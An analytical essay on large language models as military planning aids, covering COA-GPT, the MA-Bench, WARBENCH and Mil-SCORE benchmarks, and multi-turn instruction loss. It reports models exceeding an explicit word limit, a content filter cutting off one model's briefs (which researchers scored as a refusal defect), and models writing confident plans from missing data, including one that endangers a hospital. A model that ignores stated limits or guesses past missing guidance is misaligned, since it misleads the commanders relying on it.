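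A better test of intent would use a correction that states what the commander cares about and leaves the orders to the model. "I can't lose the tanks", for example, contains no coordinates or commands, so the model would have to work out which parts of the plan put the tanks at risk. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Goecks and Waytowich suggested that users could ask COA-GPT to minimize danger to their forces. This would have been an obvious thing to try, because the system was losing so many units. The March 2024 version omits the suggestion, and the experiment in both versions uses only the two explicit corrections.

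The abstract also describes COA-GPT as able to adapt plans during missions. The experiment didn't test this either, because all the corrections came before the battle started and no unit could receive a new order after that.

### What the score rewards

The scoring rule comes from Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, who designed it to train the trial-and-error programs. They wanted to encourage a program to destroy the enemy while preserving its own force. A side gains 10 points for each unit that crosses the river and each enemy unit it destroys, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats back across and each unit it loses:

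score = 10 × (crossings − retreats + enemy units destroyed − friendly units lost)

Suppose that two plans get the same number of units across and none retreat. The first destroys 12 enemy units and loses six of its own, which adds 120 − 60 = 60 points. The second destroys eight and loses two, which adds 80 − 20 = 60 points. The two plans get the same score, although the first loses three times as many of its own units.

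A commander who wants to preserve the force for another battle would choose the second plan, which leaves 14 of the 16 friendly units instead of 10. But a commander whose main job is to clear the way for a larger force might accept the extra losses, because the first plan leaves only five enemy units and the second leaves nine. The right choice depends on the purpose of the operation, the part of the intent that the mission text omitted.

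Under this rule, a unit that crosses and dies immediately scores zero, the same as one that stays safely on the near bank. If it destroys one enemy before dying, it earns 10 points. Sending every unit forward therefore doesn't lower the score, provided the units get across before they die. Capturing Lion East earns no points, so the score wouldn't show whether a corrected plan had left out that objective.

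The earlier study's average results show what the total can hide. The last column leaves out crossings and retreats.

| Player | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed | Points from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Program trained from a human example, using images | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Program trained from a human example, using unit data | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
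| Program without a human example, using images | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Program without a human example, using unit data | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

The two programs trained from a human example destroyed almost the same number of enemies, but one lost more than three times as many units as the other. The score reflects this difference well because it subtracts losses, which puts the two programs far apart. It works less well for the last two programs, whose scores differ by less than four points even though one lost on average over two more units than the other.

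This rule also casts some doubt on COA-GPT's lead. Goecks and Waytowich report that it destroyed about as many enemy units as the programs did and lost more of its own. If so, its higher score must have come largely from getting more units across the river or having fewer retreat. Either is a real achievement in a river crossing, but a commander would want to know how the points were earned.

### Gallitelli's critique

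Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, objects to COA-GPT's measures on broader grounds. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) compares them with the body counts that the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated their kills to please their superiors, and the totals didn't reflect the enemy's determination to fight on. Gallitelli worries that a planner who counts destroyed units will likewise favor attrition over a maneuver that exploits gaps in the enemy's defenses. The measures also leave out harm to civilians, the will to fight and the battle's long-term effects.

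His second complaint is that the simulation lacks friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. COA-GPT receives the exact position of every unit, and each unit carries out its order as written. Gallitelli expects the resulting plans to be excellent in the simulation but fail outside it. He also fears that precise scores will give commanders a false sense of objectivity and lead them to neglect whatever they can't measure.

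The Vietnam comparison is only partly fair. COA-GPT's total score subtracts friendly losses, and the game counts destroyed units accurately, so nobody can inflate the figures. But Gallitelli is right that a score can gradually replace the purpose it was meant to serve. The two plans that both earn 60 points are a simple example of this happening even when the counts are accurate.

Goecks and Waytowich don't seem to have published a reply, but their paper contains part of one. They describe the enemy as simplistic and say that future simulations should model enemy commanders with their own intentions and strategies. They also leave approval to a human, who can reject a plan even if it has a high score. In the system's defense, Gallitelli himself points out that a staff usually has time to evaluate only two or three courses of action. A system like this could quickly generate dozens, and the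 staff could then look for the one that best fits the commander's intent.

This is a reasonable defense of COA-GPT as a source of ideas, but it depends on the staff being able to recognize which plan fits, and the experiment didn't measure fit. Dozens of plans would also be a lot to read.

Gallitelli proposes a "COA-GPT 2.0" that would account for incomplete information and attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each plan. It would also update orders during the battle, or give units rules in advance for what to do if the situation changes. These changes would probably make the plans more robust and might reduce friendly losses. They wouldn't do much about misreading, because a system that has misunderstood the commander's purpose can accurately estimate its plan's chance of success and still be pursuing the wrong goal.

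Other researchers have started to address the passive enemy. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) describes a small benchmark that compares a friendly plan with an opposing one and allows plans to include conditional branches. Its quality scores are synthetic, and no commander gives corrections. Vidra also found and fixed a fault in the software, which stored each scenario's framing but didn't use it when generating plans, so changing the framing had no effect on their content. A staff could have the same problem with any planning tool that has a box for the commander's intent, and the simplest check is to change the intent and see whether the plan changes.

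### From typed corrections to drawing on a map

COA-GPT has since become a platform for experiments with soldiers. In July 2026 the laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in California with over 9,700 participants, according to Borgeson's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). The exercise centered on Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new system of software, data and communications for commanders. Organizers allowed much more free play than in earlier experiments, and the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quotes the commander of the 4th Infantry Division on the value of a dedicated opposing force. The exercise was far more demanding than TigerClaw, where the enemy mostly waited in place.

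Amar Marathe, who manages the COA-GPT program, regards clearly communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, especially across a team of soldiers and systems in different places. The Army Research Laboratory reported his view in a mid-exercise announcement, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). His view is more cautious than the 2024 paper's conclusion that the system had followed the commander's intent. The problem is also harder now because leaders at several levels can direct the system. In 2024 every correction came from the same script, so the model never had to reconcile a brigade commander's guidance with a battalion commander's.

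As part of its response, the laboratory now lets users give instructions by drawing on a shared map, through an interface from a company called Hyssos Tech. The company's own planning product, Sketch-Thru-Plan, lets people develop courses of action by speaking and sketching, without a keyboard or mouse. Hyssos Tech describes it as as easy to use as paper.

Drawing on a map should help a lot with misreadings about place. "Move them up behind that ridge" is hard to interpret as text, but an arrow is clear. At Balaklava, a circle around the guns on the Causeway Heights might have saved the Light Brigade. Standard military symbols can also distinguish some tasks, so an officer who draws the symbol for a screen has ruled out occupying the bridge.

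A drawing is much less useful for explaining the purpose of an order. An arrow to the north bridge doesn't show how many troops to risk for the bridge, or whether the division needs it intact tomorrow. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers had already specified the location by typing the bridge's name and coordinates. Drawing makes such explicit orders quicker to give, but the commander still has to explain their purpose in words.

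An experiment could measure the benefit by having officers privately write down what they want, then give the same corrections in text alone, by drawing alone, and with both. The laboratory has published more general plans to refine the platform with feedback from soldiers and to study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs and the skills planners need.

The Army Research Laboratory gave no results in its announcement, and it doesn't appear to have published any for COA-GPT since. Officials called the overall exercise a success, but DefenseScoop (2026) reports that they also acknowledged shortcomings in parts of the new command system. Neither judgment shows how often COA-GPT's plans matched what the soldiers meant when they drew on the map.

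## Benchmarks of military planning: what models take from the commander's guidance

The COA-GPT experiment gave the model a mission without a purpose, so it couldn't show what the model would have done with one. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking rules, can show this and lets researchers compare many models on the same work. Park, In and colleagues (2026) note in *SALUTE* that most military benchmarks mainly test static knowledge or reasoning about set scenarios. MA-Bench, from October 2026, comes closest to measuring how much of a commander's guidance ends up in what the model writes.

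### How MA-Bench works

For *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty LLMs the documents a planning staff would receive in a crisis and asked each to write a mission analysis brief. The brief is part of the joint planning process, which US headquarters use when several services operate together, but it serves the same purpose as the Army's version. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, which builds planning tools for the Pentagon.

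Planning experts invented ten crises involving real countries. Each has a packet of ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence reports, the order that starts the operation, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. The longest packet has about 243,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. The packets are deliberately incomplete. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict.

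Two good briefs can look very different, so the experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no questions about the brief instead of a single reference answer. About a third of the questions cover facts that a single document states outright. Another third require the model to combine several facts, and the rest require it to infer judgments. Most questions are about something a good brief should contain, but 157 are about mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

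The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, receives the brief and the list of items but not the packet. A requirement is worth 9 points if missing it would break the analysis, 5 if missing it would seriously weaken the analysis, and 2 if it is useful but not essential. Each mistake subtracts 5 or 9 points.

score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) ÷ points for all requirements

Suppose that the invented bridge crossing had only four items:

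| Item | Points | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the division must cross before the enemy's reserves arrive | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists holding the far bank as a task | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the north road free for ambulances | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mistake: presents as fact an unconfirmed report that the bridge has no explosives on it | −9 | Avoided | Made |
| Score | | 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875 | (16 − 9) ÷ 16 = 0.44 |

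Both briefs get three of the four items right, but Brief B scores half as much as Brief A because its one mistake could destroy the bridge and the people on it. A brief that made that same mistake and met no requirements would score −0.56. The weights matter less in practice than this example suggests, since ranking the twenty models by a plain count of correct items gives almost the same order.

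### What the models found and what they left out

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62 percent of the items right and a score of 0.574. Google's Gemma 4 31B came last with 0.302. The margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so the order of models with neighbouring scores is uncertain. Asking the models to reason for longer changed scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered them.

Sixteen of the models form the main comparison, and the other four are mostly smaller or older relatives. The sixteen met 58 percent of the requirements about stated facts, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that called for inference. Every model showed the same decline. Results also varied greatly between parts of the brief:

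| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Constraints on the operation | 71.9% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66.2% |
| Restated mission | 54.9% |
| Assumptions | 42.3% |
| Tasks, including implied ones | 41.5% |
| Decision points and areas to watch | 38.0% |
| Commander's information requirements | 30.7% |

The 66 percent for mission and intent looks fairly encouraging, but some of those requirements are easy. A model can meet one of them by copying a sentence, because the brief only has to mention that the president declared a no-fly zone and threatened to respond forcefully to more killings.

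The commander's information requirements are harder to copy. They list what the commander needs to know in time to make a particular decision. In the bridge example, the commander might need to know when the enemy's reserves start moving, because that is when to send the tanks across. To write this down, a planner has to work out which decisions the commander will face in pursuing the purpose. The gap between 66 and 31 percent suggests that models restate an intent much better than they work out its consequences. Sherman's reply to Grant was impressive because he worked out the consequences of Grant's intent.

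*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark built on military doctrine, shows a similar pattern. Models identify stated constraints and signs of hostile intent more reliably than they weigh competing values.

*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested four models on 60 questions about one training operation. The best model, GPT-4o, got 35 right. It answered 15 of the 20 questions that drew on several sources, but only 8 of the 20 that needed a single source. The researchers think models answered questions that sounded trivial from general knowledge, without opening the documents. A limit of ten steps per question also hurt the wordier models. This doesn't really contradict MA-Bench, because the result depends more on whether a model looks things up than on whether it can draw inferences. But a model writing a plan could treat a simple piece of guidance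 the same way, and write what most commanders would want without checking what this one asked for.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also sorted the 31,882 missed requirements by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60 percent were omitted entirely, 8 percent were incomplete, and less than 2 percent were wrong or unsupported. The search couldn't classify another 28 percent.

The researchers conclude that models leave things out far more often than they get things wrong. This is partly a result of the design. When an item asks whether a brief contains something, a model usually fails by not mentioning it. The 157 items about mistakes are a better test of false or harmful content, and on those the models made the mistake 27 percent of the time, or three to five times per brief. When listing known facts, they made 44 percent of the mistakes the experts had anticipated. Omissions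 are still the larger problem, but an officer has to look for mistakes too.

### Protecting civilians and planning regime change

One of the ten crises, Gulf Guardian, shows how a well-written brief can miss the intent. In the scenario, the Cuban government is killing civilians. Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution to protect them, so the US president declares a no-fly zone without UN authorization. The US force must protect civilians now. It must also prepare plans to land troops and overthrow the government, but it may not carry them out without a decision from higher authority.

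The packet warns the staff to keep the two efforts separate in fact and in appearance. Otherwise the protection of civilians will seem like a pretext for invasion, as Havana, Moscow and Beijing already allege. The corresponding item tests whether the brief points out this tension. A brief fails if it ignores the problem or makes regime change part of the main operation.

A brief might state the mission this way: "The force will enforce the no-fly zone, protect Cuban civilians, and prepare for operations ashore and a change of regime." This makes preparing for operations ashore and a change of regime one of the mission's main tasks, although these are only a contingency. The staff might then put landing craft within sight of Havana in the first week, and countries that had agreed to help protect civilians might pull out. By the definitions used for planning errors, the statement is a misreading,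 though it looks like a complete and accurate summary because an officer could find every part of it in the packet.

MA-Bench classifies this item as an inference, which it defines as an answer that appears in no document. Yet the packet's strategic overview contains almost exactly what the item requires, so a model could pass by repeating one warning from the overview, without inferring anything. If other items have the same problem, the 33 percent figure partly measures whether models notice written guidance, and failing to notice it would be a worse fault in a planner than weak inference.

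Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues find other failures in a Gulf Guardian brief by Claude Opus 5. The brief lists the regime's weaknesses in one section and calls for releasing evidence of the killings in another. It never explains how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's hold on the country, although this is the commander's whole approach. It also includes a question about whether an aircraft carrier group will be available, but doesn't connect it to the decision about going ashore.

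In a simpler failure, the brief doesn't name the seven governments that have offered help. It cites the packet's only paragraph describing them three times, but refers only to "willing regional partners". A reviewer who checked the citations would find them all correct. Another brief by the same model, from the same packet, names all seven. A model could drop a detail in the same way whenever it rewrites a plan.

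### How reliable the numbers are

Four qualified planners marked 190 answers that the judge had also marked. They split evenly on 26 of them. On the rest, the judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Pairs of planners averaged 0.43, and the judge averaged 0.40 with the planners. The judge therefore agrees with planners about as well as they agree with each other, but planners often disagree about whether a brief has made a given point.

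The judge's counts of omissions are more convincing than its counts of mistakes. According to the published percentages, the planners found that briefs had missed 73 of 122 requirements, and the judge found 71. On the 42 answers about mistakes, the planners found 7 mistakes and the judge found 19. The marking scale for mistakes was confusing because "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers reworded 13 items before the main test. It is hard to tell who was right. Until someone repeats the comparison, the figure of three to five mistakes per brief deserves much less trust than the omission figures.

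The 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions. Without it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 went from third place to first with 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words. The models had evidently identified more than they could fit within the limit, so the main test also measures how well they choose what to include. That is reasonable to measure, since a commander can't read 7,000 words before every decision.

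The 3,000-word limit was also a plain instruction, and many models broke it even though the prompt told them that the judge would never see anything beyond it. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs and Muse Spark in 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time, averaging more than 5,200 words, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An officer who asks for a one-page annex might expect similar differences between models.

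A content filter affected Claude Fable 5.1's score by cutting off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence, including every brief for one of the crises. The researchers scored the fragments as they were, sensibly treating refusal to work on some crises as a real defect in a planner.

A bigger gap is that no human staff wrote a brief for comparison, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say would take a team a week or more per crisis. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether 62 percent is poor, normal or excellent. The researchers also haven't shown that a higher score means a better analysis, because the planners marked individual items and never compared whole briefs against the packets.

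*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) provides a little evidence of how well people do. Six officers and three LLMs analysed ten disguised battles, and the researchers checked their answers against 300 known facts. The officers mentioned between 80 and 87 percent of the facts, and the models between 75 and 84 percent. The comparison somewhat favoured the models, because the researchers used the last of five runs on the grounds that it was usually the most coherent. Explaining a battle is also different from writing a staff brief. But since trained officers missed at least 13 percent of the facts, models should not be held to a perfect score.

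Scale AI's business interests are another reason for caution. The company is working on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to help draft plans and wargame courses of action (Breaking Defense, 2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale AI a $500 million contract, five times the size of the previous one (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Meta, which makes the top-scoring model, acquired 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025 (Militarnyi, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Awarded $500 Million Contract to Digitize the Pentagon*).

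There is no sign that this biased the ranking. A second judge, from Google, also put Muse Spark first, and the researchers released every brief and verdict so others can mark them again. The choice of test is a subtler concern, because a company that sells software built around LLMs benefits from evidence that an LLM alone isn't enough.

### WARBENCH: planning with missing information

MA-Bench tests whether a model uses the guidance it has. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how missing information affects a model's decisions. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and places, and asked nine models to choose a course of action. Three LLM judges scored each answer on its targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

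Li and colleagues then deleted sentences at random. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 with the full text, 0.82 with 20 percent of the sentences deleted, 0.74 with 40 percent, and 0.52 with 60 percent. Replacing 40 percent of the tactical information with conflicting reports lowered the score further than deleting 40 percent of the sentences, to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict.

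Some decline is inevitable, since nobody can position troops well around a hospital they don't know about. It is more worrying that the models still wrote confident plans once more than 40 percent of the text was missing. They based these plans on whatever simple information remained, such as the number of soldiers on each side, and didn't reliably become cautious or ask for clarification.

Li and colleagues based this on reading the outputs and give no rate for it. The test also discouraged questions, because its sample prompt requires a detailed course of action and the scoring rules give no credit for asking a question or admitting a gap. A model that replied only with a question such as "Where are the civilians?" would probably have scored close to zero. So the result shows that models don't volunteer questions when told to produce a plan, but they might ask if an officer invited them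 to. The deleted sentences described the situation rather than the commander's wishes, so the scores don't show how models handle missing intent.

One sample plan shows how fluent writing can hide a flaw. DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to plan the reopening of a supply road past a rebel-held building, with a crowded maternity hospital just behind it. The plan says the hospital will be protected and forbids the tanks to fire at the building, but it also orders snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, some of which would be in the courtyard that the building shares with the hospital. The plan's "best case" includes a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition blowing up there. The model had identified the constraint and stated it clearly, so this looks like an execution error, which a reviewer who read only the paragraph on the hospital would miss.

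The scores need careful reading because all three judges were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but only on legal compliance, not on the quality of the decisions. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, so every model is older than the leading ones in MA-Bench, and the steepness of the decline may well have changed since then.

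### A battalion planner built on Palantir's software

Both benchmarks use general-purpose models, and a tool built for military planning might do better. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to develop courses of action for a battalion. They trained a model further on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals.

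The tool produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent results and was particularly weak at graphics. The weakness at graphics is a serious gap because a battalion plan normally includes a map overlay. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), an Army brigade commander who tried AI tools made a related complaint that LLMs don't really understand three-dimensional space.

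Inconsistency could be the harder problem for an officer correcting a plan. If the same input produces different plans on different tries, the officer can't tell which changes in a new draft come from the correction and which from chance. Schroder and colleagues recommend more training on military material and better use of visual data. This might help with the map, but a model trained on more doctrine could still vary from one draft to the next.

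### What a test with several rounds would have to measure

These studies show what an officer is likely to find in the first draft. None of them measures what happens when the officer sends it back, so they show very little about later drafts.

MA-Bench would be fairly easy to extend to cover corrections, because the judge could mark the brief again after each one. But the overall score might not show that the model had dropped requirements it previously met. Suppose a Gulf Guardian brief meets 100 requirements and the officer asks for four more. The next draft adds all four but drops four others. The brief still meets 100 requirements, but the officer has lost four that he had no reason to check again. The researchers would therefore need to report separately how many requested changes the model made and how many earlier requirements it stopped meeting. Testing whether a human reviewer would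 notice the losses would require another experiment.

They would also need a control in which the model rewrites its draft without a correction, because some gains and losses will happen by chance. The COA-GPT experiment lacked this control.

Before revising the brief, the model would explain what each correction means. Planners would compare this explanation with the officer's private note of the intended meaning to detect misreadings.

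Benchmarks should also score the questions a model asks. Researchers could remove a piece of the commander's guidance and give the model credit for asking about it. They would have to deduct points for needless questions, since an officer who gets ten questions after every correction will soon stop reading them.

The hardest test would change the commander's intent partway through. In the third round of Gulf Guardian, the president could approve the landing. It would then be wrong to keep the landing out of the main operation, but the duty to protect civilians would remain. A model that preserved all earlier guidance would fail, and so would one that treated the president's latest decision as the entire mission. A few human staffs should go through the same rounds, because people also find it hard to drop part of a plan and keep the rest.

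## Experiments on vague instructions given over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known non-military experiment on giving models a task in instalments. It tested fifteen models on complete instructions and on the same instructions revealed one detail at a time. The models did 39 percent worse on average when the details came separately. A commander who corrects a draft over several rounds also reveals what he wants in pieces, so a loss on that scale would be serious. Newer models lose less, and researchers disagree about the cause.

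### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solve school maths problems, describe a table in a sentence, and summarise about twenty documents. They split each instruction so that the first piece gave the general aim and each later piece added a detail. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only says in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

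Another LLM played the user. It had the whole instruction but revealed at most one piece per message, whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked about melting could get an answer. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left to reveal.

Every model did worse on every task when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the right software commands 97.8 percent of the time from complete instructions, but only 36.3 percent of the time from pieces. It scored 98.1 percent when it received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, points out that the scoring even favoured the split instructions, because a model could answer after every message and get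 credit for its best attempt.

### Aptitude and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate two kinds of loss:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Suppose a model that used to complete ten planning tasks perfectly now averages 60 percent. If it fails the same four tasks every time, it has lost aptitude, and a staff can learn to give those four to people. If it instead succeeds on each task about six times in ten, it has lost reliability, and the staff can't tell in advance which drafts will be bad.

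Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16 percent and increased unreliability by 112 percent. On the same instruction, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum didn't solve this. GPT-4o's unreliability was then about 3 points on complete instructions but still about 30 on split ones, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the replies that follow.

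These definitions exaggerate the contrast, though. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, and on those a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still gets the full aptitude score. A fall from ten successes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability, even though an officer with time for only one draft would experience it much like a loss of ability.

### How an early guess survives

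Laban and colleagues think models answer too soon. A model that lacks details fills the gaps with assumptions, writes a complete answer, and then builds on that answer instead of starting again when new details arrive.

Suppose the commander in the bridge example begins with "Plan an attack to take the bridge by dawn." The model treats speed as the top priority, so its plan has artillery shell the far bank while tanks race up the north road. The commander replies, "We need the bridge intact." The model revises the plan so that the artillery avoids the bridge, but it keeps the bombardment. The commander then types, "Keep the north road free for ambulances," and the model moves the tanks to a slower road, so they arrive an hour after the shelling ends. Finally, he mentions that the enemy has put explosives on the bridge. The model adds a team of engineers behind the tanks to remove the explosives.

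The final plan follows everything the commander typed, but it would probably lose the bridge, because the shelling gives the enemy an hour's warning to blow it up. A planner who knew all this at the start might have sent infantry and engineers across quietly in boats. The plan includes the bombardment only because the model added it as a guess in the first round and no later instruction removed it.

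The experiment's records fit this explanation. In the programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. In the other four tasks they usually answered straight away. Their final answers were also 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to complete instructions, which suggests that they were patching earlier answers. Models also made less use of details from the middle of a conversation. By the eighth message of the summarising task, 20 percent of citations were to documents from the latest message, 13 percent to those from the first, and 8 percent each to those from the second and third.

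These are only correlations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation more directly by replaying nearly 3,000 finished conversations. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, while splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, the change corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers but made 15 percent of the right ones wrong. Earlier drafts evidently cause some of the drop in scores, but they also contain useful work, and a staff would hardly want to discard the parts of a plan it had already agreed.

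### The dispute over the cause

In a reply from February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are still able to do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They split performance in much the same way as Yang and colleagues separate misreading from execution errors:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

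The sum runs over everything the user might mean. Its first factor is execution and its second is interpretation, and Liu and colleagues think the second collapses. They think it is reasonable for a model whose training rewards helpfulness to guess early, but the guess suits an average user rather than this one. If the user then adds another detail without objecting, the model may take this as approval of its guess.

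Laban's simulated users rarely corrected a wrong assumption, but a commander who saw the bombardment in the plan could tell the model to remove it.

Liu and colleagues propose a mediator, a separate LLM that reads the conversation and rewrites the user's messages as one complete request. The model doing the task receives only the rewritten request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another LLM derived by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. One rule is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it.

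They tested this on the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 when it gets complete instructions, but the four task scores average 91.1. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7, and a tool that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. They conclude that remembering what the user said isn't enough.

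The mediator improves performance, but its success undermines their claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The information is missing in the early rounds, but by the last message the simulated user has revealed everything. The mediator works from that same conversation, and it couldn't recover more than half of the loss if the information weren't there. Training can help as well. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer split instructions as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

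The models Laban tested kept about 60 percent of their performance, with a range of 51 to 66 percent. Liu and colleagues also wrongly describe this as a nearly constant 60 percent loss across models.

Their point about passive users is stronger, though one of Laban's side experiments suggests that correction only partly fixes the problem. At the end of the conversation, the user told GPT-4o that its earlier answers were wrong and repeated every piece of the instruction. Its score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to the 93.0 it got from complete instructions. When given the same pieces in a fresh conversation, it scored 90.9. A specific correction such as "drop the bombardment" might well work better than a general complaint, but the commander first has to notice that the bombardment was a guess.

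When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. A mediator automates this, but in Liu's design the user doesn't see the rewritten request. If the mediator misreads the commander's intent, it gives the planning model an instruction that is clear and complete but wrong. Showing the officer the rewritten request for approval first would be easy, and would work rather like a backbrief.

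### Whether the drop has shrunk

Models still lose accuracy when instructions are given over several turns, but less than before. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had retested the six tasks on newer models and found a loss of 33 percent, down from 39. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 percent.

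Li and colleagues' replay study from September 2026 also suggests a modest improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.14 and Grok 4.5's by 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the much older GPT-4o. But progress isn't steady, as GPT-5.2 lost more of its performance in Liu and colleagues' tests (47 percent) than the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini (38 percent).

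Some loss also remains in tests of other kinds of conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests models on requests that depend on the earlier conversation. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on second follow-ups. Across models the difference was 2 to 16 points, although the automated judge didn't have all the earlier evidence and may have scored some follow-ups unfairly.

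Good results on single requests are a poor guide to how a system handles vague instructions given over several turns. In Li and colleagues' study, Grok 4.5 scored best with complete instructions, but at least one other model's score dropped less without them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and the system that was best at finding answers from a single message had the largest drop over several messages.

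Armed forces that want to run a model on their own secure computers may need a publicly downloadable one, and such models may be worse at following instructions over several turns. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge update* tests whether models retain instructions, recall what the user said and revise a document over several turns. GPT-5 Thinking scored 63.19, while three downloadable models scored between 41 and 46. The gap was widest in revising documents and remembering relevant information, both essential for correcting a plan. These models are now old, and none of the results above covers GPT-6 Astra or Muse Spark 1.3, two of the models in MA-Bench, so the current drop could be smaller.

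### Whether models ask when they should

A model that asked whether the bridge had to stay intact would not have planned the bombardment. Models seldom ask such questions, either in WARBENCH, where asking earned no credit, or elsewhere.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can identify an ambiguous question when asked to, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Adding reference documents made them even less likely to ask. This is a problem for a military staff, which will normally give the model orders and intelligence reports. An officer could try asking the model what is unclear about an instruction before requesting a plan.

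Models differ greatly in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When models did ask, their first question came on average 43 to 50 percent of the way through the work, and by then much of a plan might depend on a guess. The problem may also get worse over a long session. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten models asked too little, a tendency that grew as the conversation went on.

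Agents' results also depend on which information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 48 computing tasks and removed different parts of the instructions. The agents combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test, so Huang and colleagues used the same agents' results with complete instructions to estimate how well they would have done with answers.

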